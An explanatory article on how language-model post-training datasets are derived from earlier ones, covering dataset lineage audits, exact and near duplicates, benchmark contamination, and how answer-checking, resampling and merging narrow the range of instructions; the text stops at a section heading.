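# Recursive dataset derivation and the narrowing of instructions in language model post-training

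## What are instruction datasets, and how is one made from another?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Pretraining alone does not make it a useful assistant. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) gave tasks to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had only been pretrained, and found that it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Post-training comes next and teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and behave as its developers intend.

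Much of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples that pair an instruction (the request or problem, also called a prompt or query) with a response, then adjust the model until it tends to produce such responses. An instruction dataset is a collection of these examples, normally one per row. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Discrete Fourier Transform* (2024) reprints a short example from Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023. The instruction is "Transform the following sentence into the passive voice", the input is "I bought a book", and the response is "A book was bought by me". Other datasets contain requests for essays, proofs or working programs, and a single response can include pages of reasoning.

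Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require a dataset to include written responses. The model attempts a problem, often many times, and a program compares its final answer with a known result or runs its code against tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely. An RLVR dataset needs only problems and a way to check solutions, so a new RLVR dataset can reuse little from an earlier one except its problems.

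At first, people wrote the responses used in supervised fine-tuning. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2025) notes that most human-made datasets have stayed small because paying annotators or gathering conversations from users is expensive. Now a model usually writes the responses, in a procedure called distillation. The model that writes them is the teacher model, and the model that learns from them is the student.

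### Five ways to derive a dataset

Derivation means building a new dataset from an existing one. Anyone who downloads a public dataset can do this, and most dataset builders do. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which maps the ancestry of public post-training datasets, sorts derivations into five kinds. The table gives a plain name for each, with the paper's term in brackets.

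| Operation | What happens to the instruction | What happens to the response |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (semantic evolution) | Becomes harder, more specific or differently worded | New, since the old one no longer fits |
| Re-answering (chain-of-thought distillation) | Stays the same | New, from a stronger teacher, often with long written reasoning |
| Generating from seeds (synthetic generation) | New, with old examples as the model's guide | New |
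| Fusing (structured fusion) | Several combine into one | New, covering the combined problem |
| Copying (direct inclusion or subset) | Stays the same, though the builder may drop some | Stays the same |

Suppose one problem asks for the price of three tickets and another asks how long a sum of savings will last. A builder can fuse them by making the answer to the first a quantity in the second, and the teacher then has to solve both. A hundred problems allow 4,950 such pairs, so fusion can produce many rows from the same problems.

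Builders also combine operations, or copy only part of each row. Zhu and colleagues started with 1.92 million conversations from seven existing collections, removed noise and near-duplicates until 690,000 remained, and kept only the user's opening request from each. They scored these requests for difficulty and retained 29,000, which they used as examples for a model that wrote about a million new instructions on subjects taken from web documents.

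### From 175 tasks to millions of rows

The best-known family of instruction datasets begins with 175 tasks that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand with their labmates at the University of Washington, each with one instruction and one worked example. Their program drew eight instructions at a time from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier by GPT-3, and prompted GPT-3 to continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an output for each new instruction, and an input if the task needed one. A filter kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, was below 0.7 against every existing instruction. The filter also rejected instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", because a text model usually cannot carry them out.

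The result was 52,445 instructions and 82,439 rows. Most of the extra rows pair an existing instruction with a new input, such as another sentence to classify. Wang and colleagues then checked 200 rows by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the response was acceptable in only 58%. So they re-answered even this first dataset in the family. They kept the instructions and inputs, had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite all the outputs, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the new version. It did 10% better in human evaluation than GPT-3 trained on the original rows.

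*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the same 175 seeds as Self-Instruct and a simplified version of its procedure. It used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions well, to generate 52,000 unique instructions and their responses for less than $500. Alpaca's instructions were newly generated rather than copied from Self-Instruct, although the two datasets are nearly the same size.

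*Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to use GPT-4 as a teacher for this kind of data. Peng and colleagues reused Alpaca's 52,000 instructions unchanged and collected one GPT-4 answer to each. They also had ChatGPT translate the instructions into Chinese and GPT-4 answer the translations. When human judges compared the two resulting English-language models on helpfulness, they gave 54% of their votes to the one trained on GPT-4's answers and 20% to the one trained on Alpaca's.

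In the same paper, GPT-4's answers were longer than the old ones but had a shorter tail of unusual verb and noun combinations. Peng and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's filter against similar instructions explains the difference. The change of teacher seems a more likely cause, because both datasets contain the same filtered instructions. Whatever the cause, the responses in a dataset can become less varied while its instructions stay the same.

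*WizardLM* (2023) describes a rewriting method, Evol-Instruct, which also began with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT received every instruction with one of six rewriting prompts, picked at random. Five make the task harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps or complicating the input. The sixth asks for a new, rarer instruction in the same domain, which is close to generating from seeds. ChatGPT answered the resulting instructions, and a filter removed failures, such as rewrites that added no information. Including the starting set, there were about 250,000 instructions.

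Other builders copied examples from existing datasets. *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) describes AlpaGasus as 9,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT scored highly enough to keep. teknium's *OpenHermes-7B* describes a merged dataset of 242,000 entries, whose sources include the GPT-4 answers to Alpaca's instructions and a set of 70,000 entries from WizardLM. Alpaca's instructions therefore enter OpenHermes twice, in their original wording with the GPT-4 answers and largely as rewrites through WizardLM.

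Researchers were still deriving new datasets from older ones in 2025. In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pooled about seven million rows from public datasets and picked out the rare and difficult ones as seeds. The seeds include 13,490 rows from the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, 32,589 from a Chinese version of it and 88,681 from a later WizardLM release. They applied Evol-Instruct again to the seeds, added questions aimed at a trained model's weak points, and produced about 1.47 million new instructions. In the same year, *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from the original 175 tasks.

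These millions of rows contain more than 175 tasks' worth of ideas. Wang and colleagues found that many of the instructions GPT-3 wrote shared little wording with any seed task, and each later model added material from its own pretraining. They expected the method to be weaker on uncommon and creative instructions, however, because a model helps most with the kinds of request that are frequent in its pretraining text.

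### Why builders reuse data

The most obvious reason to derive a dataset from an existing one is that new instructions take money and time to produce. *WizardLM* describes human annotation as extremely expensive and slow, and adds that tired annotators write too few difficult tasks. Machine generation is cheaper but can still be slow. The first stage of *REFINE-AF*, which ran on small open models, took about 20 days to produce 15,000 instructions, while downloading an existing set of 52,000 takes minutes.

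An existing dataset also has known strengths and faults. The hand check of Self-Instruct found that the instructions were mostly sound but the responses were often wrong, so a builder with access to a better model has good reason to keep the instructions and replace the responses. Filtering by score, as in AlpaGasus, follows the same reasoning but keeps or removes whole rows.

Another reason to reuse instructions is comparability. Taori and colleagues said they released Alpaca partly so that academic researchers could run controlled comparisons on standard data. Peng and colleagues ran one such comparison, changing the teacher while holding the instructions and training schedule fixed. The WizardLM team replaced Alpaca's responses with ChatGPT's before comparing models, so that a difference in teachers would not be mistaken for a difference in instructions.

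### Lineage graphs and source datasets

A lineage graph records these relations. Each point is a dataset, and an arrow runs from each dataset to every dataset built from it. Li and colleagues write the graph as *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of datasets and *E* the set of arrows, and label each arrow with the kind of derivation. Following the arrows backwards from any dataset leads to its source datasets, which have no known upstream dataset.

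A source dataset can be mostly machine-written. Self-Instruct counts as one because people wrote its 175 seeds without reference to existing datasets, but GPT-3 wrote nearly everything else in it. The word "known" matters because the tracing relies on documentation, so if a builder doesn't document an ingredient, its arrow is missing. If a builder says only that a dataset is "based on" another, Li and colleagues' software infers the kind of derivation from context or records it as plain copying.

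An arrow also doesn't show how much data was reused. The one from Self-Instruct to Alpaca stands for 175 examples, while the one from Alpaca to its GPT-4 version stands for all 52,000 instructions. Li and colleagues trace a merged dataset called open-instruct-v1 to Self-Instruct along two paths, one direct and one through Alpaca. Such shared ancestry is a good reason to look for duplicates, but counting them requires comparing the rows.

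### Rows and distinct instructions

Suppose a builder takes 100 instructions and has ten teacher models answer each one. The new dataset has 1,000 rows but still only 100 distinct instructions. A student model may well learn more from ten answers than from one, and the GPT-4 version of Alpaca suggests that even a single better answer helps. Li and colleagues observe that instructions often stay the same through several rounds of reuse while the responses change. Advertised row counts can therefore rise for years without comparable growth in the number of distinct instructions.

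Distinct instructions are easy to count when Alpaca is merged with its GPT-4 version, which gives 104,000 rows and 52,000 instructions. Adding the Chinese translation makes the count less clear, since it repeats almost all the same tasks in new text. Rewritten instructions are even harder to count because one extra constraint may change a problem completely or hardly at all. The quantity of interest is therefore the effective instruction space, the range of different instructions in a dataset after discounting copies and near-copies. Any figure for it depends on how similar two instructions must be to count as one.

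Re-answering adds rows without changing that range. Selection can shrink it. AlpaGasus keeps at most 9,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, though how much variety was lost depends on how many of the discarded instructions were near-copies. Model collapse, the degradation of models over successive rounds of training on model-made data, is a separate issue because it happens to models, not datasets. A dataset can repeat its instructions many times without any model having trained on its own outputs.

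## How far do current datasets share the same sources?

The Alpaca family is only one line of descent, and much of it dates from 2023. Three audits have since examined larger groups of datasets. Two, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trace the datasets' ancestry using what their builders wrote about them. The third compares the problems themselves, but only in mathematics data for RLVR. Both methods show that most public mathematics datasets draw on a small group of heavily reused sources. There is much less evidence of sharing among general-purpose instruction datasets.

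### Ancestry from documentation

Li and colleagues started from 83 popular text datasets on Hugging Face, the site where most builders publish their data. A group of language model agents, each with one job, works through a queue of datasets. One agent collects links to the paper, code and blog posts from a dataset's description page, and a faster model fetches and condenses them. Several agents then read this material in parallel and name the datasets that the builder used. They must leave out any dataset mentioned only as a comparison or as a benchmark (a standard test for models). Each answer includes the kind of derivation, a confidence rating and the supporting passage.

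Another agent merges the answers, matches informal names to Hugging Face identifiers, and deletes any link whose source is newer than the dataset supposedly built from it. The sources it finds then join the queue. Tracing stops at source datasets and at datasets from before 2020. People review the links the agents mark as uncertain. From the 83 starting points, the agents reached 430 datasets connected by 971 links.

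| Field | Datasets | Average depth | Share that are source datasets | Most reused (number of datasets built directly from each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 2.92 | 38% | MATH (19), GSM8K (14), NuminaMath-CoT (13) |
| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 48% | OpenThoughts-114k and four others (3 each) |
| Code | 98 | 2.12 | 44% | TACO (11), APPS (10), CodeContests (9) |
| General | 285 | 1.05 | 68% | FLAN (7), Alpaca (6), a set of ShareGPT conversations (5) |

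Depth is the number of derivation steps between a dataset and its sources. The field counts add up to more than 430 because some datasets belong to several fields.

Mathematics datasets are the most clearly concentrated on a few sources. Two of these date from 2021: MATH, which contains 12,500 problems from school competitions, and GSM8K, which contains word problems at primary-school level. NuminaMath-CoT, from July 2024, has about 859,000 problems and solutions. It is itself derived partly from MATH and GSM8K, but 13 later datasets start from it. The three most reused code datasets all consist largely of programming-contest problems. Science has little data of its own, since only 16% of the links into science datasets come from other science datasets.

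General data looks different, since even its most reused dataset, FLAN, has only seven direct descendants. However, some of the general figures depend on a few very large collections. Four of these (FineWeb, xP3, P3 and the Aya collection) together account for 314 of the 971 links, and FineWeb is a pretraining corpus of web text, not an instruction dataset. Most of the datasets that these four combine probably have no upstream dataset, which would help to explain why so many general datasets count as sources.

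The gap in average depth between mathematics and general data almost disappears in *OpenDataArena* (2025), the Shanghai laboratory's earlier audit. It applied nearly the same method to 70 leading datasets and produced a graph of almost the same size, with 411 datasets and 941 links, but the average depth was 5.18 for mathematics and 4.83 for general data. The two papers probably average over different datasets. If Li and colleagues give source datasets a depth of zero, their general average is low mainly because 68% of general datasets are sources. The remaining general datasets would average about 3.3 steps, against 4.7 for the remaining mathematics datasets, so a general dataset with any ancestors can still have quite a long ancestry.

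In the earlier audit, MATH, GSM8K and NuminaMath-CoT are also the most reused mathematics datasets, with 16, 13 and 13 uses. This is weak confirmation, because the laboratory and the method are the same. *OpenDataArena* attributes 435 upstream datasets to AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a large merged dataset, even though the whole graph has only 411. The count presumably includes a source once for each path that leads to it, so it measures the number of paths more than the number of sources.

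Large merged datasets can be built in the same way and still differ in content. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) compares two of the largest open ones, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk. Tulu 3 combines user requests and specialised problems filtered from existing collections with prompts from GPT-4o to fill the gaps. SmolTalk combines machine-written conversations with existing mathematics and coding data. Mathematics makes up 36% of Tulu 3 and 23% of SmolTalk. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice make up about 10% of Tulu 3 and 30% of SmolTalk. In Tulu 3, 95% of conversations have a single turn, while 70% of SmolTalk's have several.

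### Has the supply of new sources dried up?

Li and colleagues also found 41 new general source datasets from 2024 but only five from 2025, and concluded that the collection of broad raw text has levelled off. Over the same two years, the number of datasets with known ancestors rose from 18 to 33 in mathematics and from 6 to 12 in science.

The drop from 41 to 5 probably overstates the decline. A source dataset enters the graph only if it is one of the 83 starting points or if somebody has already built on it, and a dataset from late 2025 has had little time to be chosen or built on. Some dates are also wrong. Li and colleagues date FineWeb to September 2021, but its builders released it in 2024. The shift towards rebuilding mathematics data is easier to believe, since a derived dataset can enter the graph as a starting point before anyone builds on it. However, the choice of popular starting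 points affects that count too.

### Exact duplicates and what they miss

To count repeated rows, Li and colleagues computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of every row. They counted a row as redundant only if its instruction, input and output all exactly matched those of another row.

By this measure, 17 of the 83 datasets have a redundancy rate above 1%. The highest is 46.48%, in open-instruct-v1. Two coding datasets follow, opc-sft-stage2 at 27.96% and codeforces-cots at 23.12%. The tenth-highest rate is only 3.92%. The other 66 datasets have almost no exact repetition.

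Repetition can enter a dataset unnoticed, as it did in Fast-Math-R1-SFT, a mathematics dataset with a rate of 5.30%. It includes both OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, which itself draws on OpenR1, so a row that passes unchanged along both routes appears twice. Light-R1's own sources also overlap. It draws on NuminaMath-CoT through both OpenR1 and OpenThoughts-114k, and on MATH through two other datasets.

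A single NuminaMath problem can reach Fast-Math directly from OpenR1, from OpenR1 through Light-R1, or from OpenThoughts through Light-R1. The copies from OpenR1 carry the same response, so the test can detect them as duplicates. The copy from OpenThoughts may carry a response that a model wrote separately. The test then counts it as a new row because its output differs, even though the student model trains on the same problem again.

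The test always misses re-answered rows in this way, so 5.30% is the minimum share of repeated instructions in Fast-Math, and the true share could be much higher. For the other datasets in the list, a low redundancy rate is a poor indicator of how many distinct instructions a dataset contains.

The graph doesn't always explain the duplicates that the test finds. Li and colleagues attribute the 46.48% rate in open-instruct-v1 to its two paths from Self-Instruct. But the path through Alpaca carries only the 175 seed tasks, which can't produce that many exact copies, so most of them must have another origin. Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT has a rate of 19.89%, yet Li and colleagues list it elsewhere as having no upstream dataset, so no two traced paths can meet in it. Ordinary duplicates within one collection seem a more likely cause.

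### Tracing the problems themselves

An audit of instructions has to compare only the instructions, not the responses. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, using a method called ATLAS. They gathered 13 RLVR datasets and five earlier collections that those datasets draw on, including two versions of NuminaMath. Dataset builders often add their own formatting instructions to a problem, so the researchers inspected 30 to 50 examples from each dataset and collection by hand and removed these additions.

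Huang and colleagues then matched the problems in stages. They computed a 40-character hash for each problem, which finds exact copies with little computation. They went through the datasets in order of release, recording where each problem first appeared and where it reappeared. For problems still without a source, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They found the nearest known problem and judged the match by hand. If more than 1% of problems remained unmatched, they looked for clues to a missing source, added candidate datasets and ran the matching again.

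Over 99.7% of the 1,450,827 problems on the final list were attributed to 20 sources, and 4,074 were left unexplained. The published sizes of the 18 datasets and collections add up to about 3.7 million rows, or roughly two and a half rows per problem on the list. This ratio is approximate because cleaning removes some rows and the two NuminaMath versions overlap by design, but it gives a better idea of how often problems recur than a test that also requires identical responses.

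The two largest sources are 342,217 Chinese school problems and 296,998 olympiad problems, which together make up 44% of the total. Another 31% comes from sources that Huang and colleagues class as synthetic, meaning that a model or program wrote or altered the problems. These shares describe the whole pool, including the older collections, and individual datasets use the sources in quite different proportions, so the shares don't show what a typical RLVR dataset contains.

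The number 20 also depends on how finely one divides the sources. Huang and colleagues got it by merging 35 narrower labels, and one of the 20 combines five sets of basic arithmetic problems. A few labels, such as "dapo" and "big_math", are the names of the RLVR datasets in which the problems first appeared. A different grouping would change the total but not the main finding that few of the 13 datasets introduced much new material.

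DeepMath-103K is the main exception. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that they avoided the usual competition collections and took most of their problems from discussions on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. They then compared their dataset with other open RLVR datasets, treating two problems as the same if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.98. About 82,800 of their 103,000 problems appeared in none of the others. Five of the other datasets had very similar distributions of embeddings, although their builders had worked separately. The researchers had an interest in showing that their dataset was new, but ATLAS supports them. It credits DeepMath with 97,025 forum problems, which later builders rarely reused.

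In Li and colleagues' graph, however, DeepMath is one of the deepest datasets, with eight steps of ancestry, because He and colleagues took the forum discussions from datasets that others had already compiled. Those datasets have long histories, mostly unrelated to the forum material. A dataset with a long ancestry can therefore still contain unusually fresh problems, so depth alone is a poor guide to overlap.

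### Benchmark questions travel the same paths

A dataset derived from another can inherit benchmark questions as readily as any others. If a model is trained on those questions, its later score on that benchmark may reflect memory more than ability. Researchers call this problem contamination. Li and colleagues searched for exact copies of questions from five benchmarks, ignoring the responses, and found contamination in 19 datasets.

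Their main example is Caco-1.3M, which did not include Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, directly but drew on two datasets that did. DeepScaleR contains 79.48% of the Omni-MATH questions and Big-Math contains 57.97%. Caco inherited 1,672 of the 4,406 questions, or 37.95%. Its share is probably smaller than either parent's because of rewriting and filtering, though exact matching would also miss reworded questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also lists Omni-MATH among DeepScaleR's sources, so the agents' finding is not the only evidence for that link.

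The same thing happens outside mathematics. OpenHermes-2.5, a larger successor to the merged dataset OpenHermes, contains 62% of TheoremQA, a benchmark of questions that require university-level theorems. These came through an earlier dataset, Open-Platypus. UltraFeedback includes 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

A path in the graph from one dataset to another doesn't prove that the later one contains questions from the earlier one. Li and colleagues trace a path from TheoremQA through Open-Platypus, OpenHermes and a web-based dataset to DeepMath. But when He and colleagues built DeepMath, they took only forum material from that web-based dataset, then removed problems that resembled questions in a long list of benchmarks. DeepMath is not on the list of datasets with measured TheoremQA contamination. Tracing is an easy way to find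 where datasets might share questions, but confirming that they do requires comparing the questions themselves.

In a broader search, Huang and colleagues compared the RLVR datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked instances across datasets. They counted only pairs with an embedding similarity of at least 90%, but saw many more leaks at around 80%, especially where a builder had turned a multiple-choice question into an open one. The total seems to include repeats of the same question in several datasets, since their source list has only 6,093 distinct problems from sets that began as benchmarks.

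Two examples show why simple text matching can miss overlap between training and test problems. One problem in DeepScaleR differs from a question in MATH-500, a test set taken from MATH, only in line breaks and mathematical formatting. In another pair, the training problem asks for the largest possible number of moves in a game that ends with the number 2ⁿ. The benchmark version fixes the final number at 2⁴⁰ and adds a genie who is irrelevant to the problem. A model that had learned the general formula would only need to substitute 40 for *n*.

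Whether a dataset causes contamination sometimes depends on how it is used. Huang and colleagues point out that Omni-MATH and some similar sets have no official training and test split. A builder can reasonably train on such a set and test on something else. This is harder when datasets are built from other datasets, because someone who downloads Caco several steps later may test on Omni-MATH without knowing that many of its questions are already in the training data.

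Large developers can check for this themselves. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes a search of post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks. The developers shortlisted similar pairs and had a model judge whether each was a copy, a paraphrase or just alike in style. The 20,671 rows they removed made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of the total.

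### How shared sources can hide a narrow range

Leaked questions raise scores on the benchmarks that researchers would use to detect missing skills. If a dataset and the tests both consist mainly of competition mathematics, repeating familiar kinds of problem may raise the score without exposing a weakness in, say, statistics or practical planning.

Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve this. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes leaked questions from two less obvious problems. In the first, the training data doesn't include the benchmark but does include the material it was written from. In the second, the questions are new, but the model has trained on so many with the same pattern that it can skip the reasoning they should require. Keeping the test questions secret prevents neither problem. Both seem likely in mathematics, where training sets and tests often draw on the same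 competitions.

He and colleagues searched the 2.87 million questions they had collected, before cleaning, for overlap with benchmarks. They marked a benchmark question as contaminated if a language model judged any collected question to be the same or a paraphrase. They flagged 90% of the questions in AIME24 and AMC23, two American math competition exams, and 76.6% of MATH-500. But two of the matches they print pair different questions. One pairs a count of all paths across a 20-by-20 grid with a count of paths across an 8-by-8 grid that turn exactly four times. The other pairs two coin problems with different coins. The 90% figure therefore overstates how many questions leaked, though it does show that the collected questions cover most kinds of problem in the two exams.

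### What happens after the leaked problems are removed?

Huang and colleagues tested how much leaked problems matter by training two small Qwen3 base models with reinforcement learning on DeepScaleR and on DAPO-Math-17k, with and without those problems. The average below covers seven mathematics benchmarks. MATH-500 is separate because they used it to choose which version of each model to keep.

| Base model | Training data | Average before | Average after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
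|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeepScaleR | 14.1 | 14.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-Math-17k | 14.6 | 15.0 | 59.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | 24.4 | 26.1 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO-Math-17k | 29.4 | 29.6 | 79.4 | 77.7 |

The average score rose in all four comparisons. Huang and colleagues suggest that leaked problems may be noisy or hard to learn from. Only the 1.7-point gain for the larger model on DeepScaleR looks substantial. Much of it comes from AIME24, where the score rose from 16.9 to 23.4, or about two more correct answers on a 30-question exam. The larger model's 0.2-point gain on DAPO could easily be chance. In another table in the paper, the model trained on cleaned DAPO data averages 29.3, slightly below the score before cleaning.

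MATH-500 scores fell in three of the four cases, as expected if the leaked copies had been raising them. Removing leaked problems probably lowers scores little or not at all on average. This doesn't show that contamination is harmless in general, because memorisation may be a larger problem in supervised fine-tuning, where the model sees full solutions.

Cleaning the post-training data may also come too late. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by giving them a few test questions and letting them continue the text. Some models wrote out complete questions from the same benchmark, with options and answers, that weren't in the input. If a base model learned a test during pretraining, its score after reinforcement learning is suspect even if the later data was carefully filtered.

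### What the audits cannot see

All three audits depend to some extent on documentation, which is often poor. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 3,338 datasets and found that 34.7% had no description file. Of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, only 7.1% had declared training datasets. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) could identify upstream or downstream relations for only 68 of 2,406 datasets, and found none that had gone through several rounds of derivation. Li and colleagues also read papers and blog posts, and found ancestries up to nine steps long. The difference is partly due to their choice of popular datasets, but it also suggests that a simple search misses most relations.

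The agents also miss some links. Li and colleagues treat GPT4-LLM-Cleaned and openr1_hard as having no upstream source, and include them among the sources for a more varied dataset that they build. Judging by their names, the first is a cleaned copy of the GPT-4 answers to Alpaca's instructions, and the second is a selection from OpenR1. Missing links make the data look more independent than it is. Agents can also record links that don't exist, and people review only the links that the agents rate as uncertain, so a false link rated as certain may remain in the graph.

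ATLAS is less affected by bad documentation because it compares the problems themselves, but it takes a lot of manual work and covers only mathematics. It traces some branches back to datasets from about 2014 and no further. Nobody has yet done the same for general instructions, where rewriting is common and the same request can be worded in entirely different ways. The graph may therefore show general data as wide and shallow partly because the evidence is poorer.

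The audits also cover public datasets better than the models people use. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) started from the models instead, tracing the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from their technical reports. They recorded 2,778 links, and a second researcher who classified a sample of 285 agreed almost perfectly with the first. NuminaMath-CoT was again among the common ancestors. One path leads to OLMo 3, an open model whose developers avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the licence. But the developers took prompts from OpenThoughts3, which includes Big-Math prompts that Llama 3.1 had rewritten. Developers can therefore use public datasets without noticing everything those datasets inherit from earlier sources.

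Far fewer sources can be traced for closed models. Hong and colleagues' map of OLMo 3 has 681 models, datasets and other items, compared with 56 for Claude 4 and 38 for GPT-4, and evaluation benchmarks make up a large part of the smaller maps. Companies that can pay experts or draw on real user requests may depend much less on MATH and NuminaMath than academic builders do. They may also reuse their own earlier data heavily. Their published reports don't contain enough detail to tell.

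## By what steps does reuse narrow the range of instructions?

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li and colleagues argue that repeated derivation narrows the range of problems that datasets cover, because instructions often stay the same while responses change. They support this claim with a citation and don't measure how a dataset's instructions change from one round to the next. The claim groups together processes that have different effects. Copying leaves the range unchanged, filtering and random sampling shrink it, merging changes how often each instruction appears, and rewriting can narrow or widen it.

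### Exact reuse

Re-answering adds rows without removing instructions, so it lowers only the number of distinct instructions per row. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately collected many answers to each training problem in MATH and GSM8K. It left the problems unchanged and had a model answer each one until it had 40 correct responses or reached a limit on attempts. The resulting dataset has about 591,000 rows but only about 15,000 problems. A sample of 100,000 rows contains at most about 15,000 different problems, whereas 100,000 rows without repeats would contain 100,000. Exact reuse therefore matters most to developers who have a fixed training budget and judge datasets by their size.

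### Filtering by the teacher's success

Distillation often includes a check in which the teacher attempts each problem several times, a program compares its final answers with a known result, and the builder keeps only the correct responses. If every attempt fails, the builder discards the instruction too. An instruction that the teacher solves with probability *p* on each attempt survives *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

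As an illustration, the table applies this formula to rounds of four attempts, assuming that the rounds are independent and that *p* never changes.

| Chance of success per attempt (*p*) | Instructions left after one round | Instructions left after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 99.99% | 99.97% |

The dataset becomes easier without anyone intending it, because nearly all the easy instructions survive while about four-fifths of those with *p* = 0.2 are gone by the third round.

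Tong and colleagues measured a loss like this in part of MetaMathQA, a widely used dataset for which GPT-3.5 wrote new answers to MATH's training problems. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels has the most problems, but it supplied only 10.5% of the rows, and 51.1% of its problems had no correct new response. The bias was weaker for GSM8K, whose problems are easier. GPT-3.5 is now a very weak teacher, and a current model would solve nearly all of MATH. With a stronger teacher, the same filter removes problems near that teacher's limit instead.

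Real rounds are also correlated, because different teachers often fail on the same problems. Suppose that half the instructions in a dataset are beyond every teacher and the other half have *p* = 0.4. With four attempts per instruction, 44% of the instructions survive the first round. If each later round removed the same proportion, only 8% would be left after three rounds. The actual figure would be 33%, because the first round removes all the impossible instructions and most of the others pass each later round. Compounding the first round's survival rate therefore overstates the total loss.

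Correlation also makes the loss harder to repair. If three builders separately filter the same instructions with *p* = 0.2, about 93% of the instructions survive in at least one of the three datasets, and merging the datasets recovers them. But an instruction that no teacher can solve is missing from all three. Losing some of these instructions does no harm, because a problem with a wrong reference answer fails in the same way as one that is too hard.

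More attempts help keep problems that are hard but solvable. An instruction with *p* = 0.02 has an 8% chance of being kept after four attempts and an 87% chance after a hundred. Tong and colleagues found that a model with only 7 billion parameters could solve 90% of 500 MATH test problems at least once, given more than 100 tries at each, so they gave hard problems more attempts when they built their datasets. This takes more computation, and a model that tries often enough will sometimes reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer doesn't detect.

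Builders of reinforcement learning datasets often remove easy problems as well. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all the attempts succeed or all fail. *SwS* (2025) describes a method that generates mathematics problems aimed at a model's weaknesses and keeps only those that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. Nearly 35% of the problems passed, for models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For example, if a model made eight attempts at each problem and *p* were its chance of success on each attempt, this rule would keep 93% of problems with *p* = 0.5, 50% of those with *p* = 0.2 and 19% of those with *p* = 0.9. The remaining problems suit one model's current ability, so a much stronger or weaker model may learn little from them.

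Checking final answers also limits the kinds of task in a dataset. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) note in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* that theorem proving and creative writing have no final answer to compare. A builder who relies on such checks must leave these tasks out or judge them another way.

### Random loss

Instructions can disappear even if the selection favours none of them. Suppose a builder draws *N* rows at random from a set of *N* distinct instructions, returning each row before the next draw. The chance of never drawing a particular instruction is (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, which is about 37% for a large set, so about 63% of the instructions remain. If the builder repeats the procedure on each new set, a surviving share *s* becomes 1 − e⁻ˢ in the next round. This leaves 47% of the original instructions after two rounds, 37% after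 three and 16% after ten. The row count stays the same because duplicates replace the missing instructions.

Topics with few instructions tend to disappear first. After three rounds, a topic that began with one instruction has a 63% chance of being gone. The chance is about 25% for a topic that began with three instructions and about 1% for one that began with ten.

These figures are also illustrative, since builders rarely resample whole datasets this way. Generating instructions from seeds is closer to resampling, because the program picks examples at random, so some seeds lead to many new instructions and others to none. Keeping a random half of the dataset each round loses instructions even faster, leaving 12.5% after three rounds, but the falling row count makes the loss obvious.

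### Merging

In the lineage graph below, dataset A contains 100 instructions. B and C each contain all of A's instructions with new answers, plus 100 instructions of their own. D merges B with C, and E merges D with B.

```
      ┌───────────┐
      │           ↓
A ──→ B ──→ D ──→ E
│           ↑
└───→ C ────┘
```

An instruction from A can reach E through B alone, through B and D, or through C and D. Unless someone removes duplicates, it appears in E once for each path.

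| Where the instruction first appeared | Paths to E | Rows in E | Share of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 300 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 200 | 33% |
| C | 1 | 100 | 17% |

E still contains all 300 distinct instructions, but training on it uses A's instructions three times as often as C's. The three routes from NuminaMath to Fast-Math-R1-SFT can have the same effect unless the builder removes repeated instructions, not just identical rows.

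Merging can also cause actual losses later. If someone samples a random tenth of E's rows, each instruction from A has about a 27% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 10% for an instruction from C. Instructions from heavily reused sources therefore survive later selection more often, even when they are no better than the rest.

### How far new instructions move from their seeds

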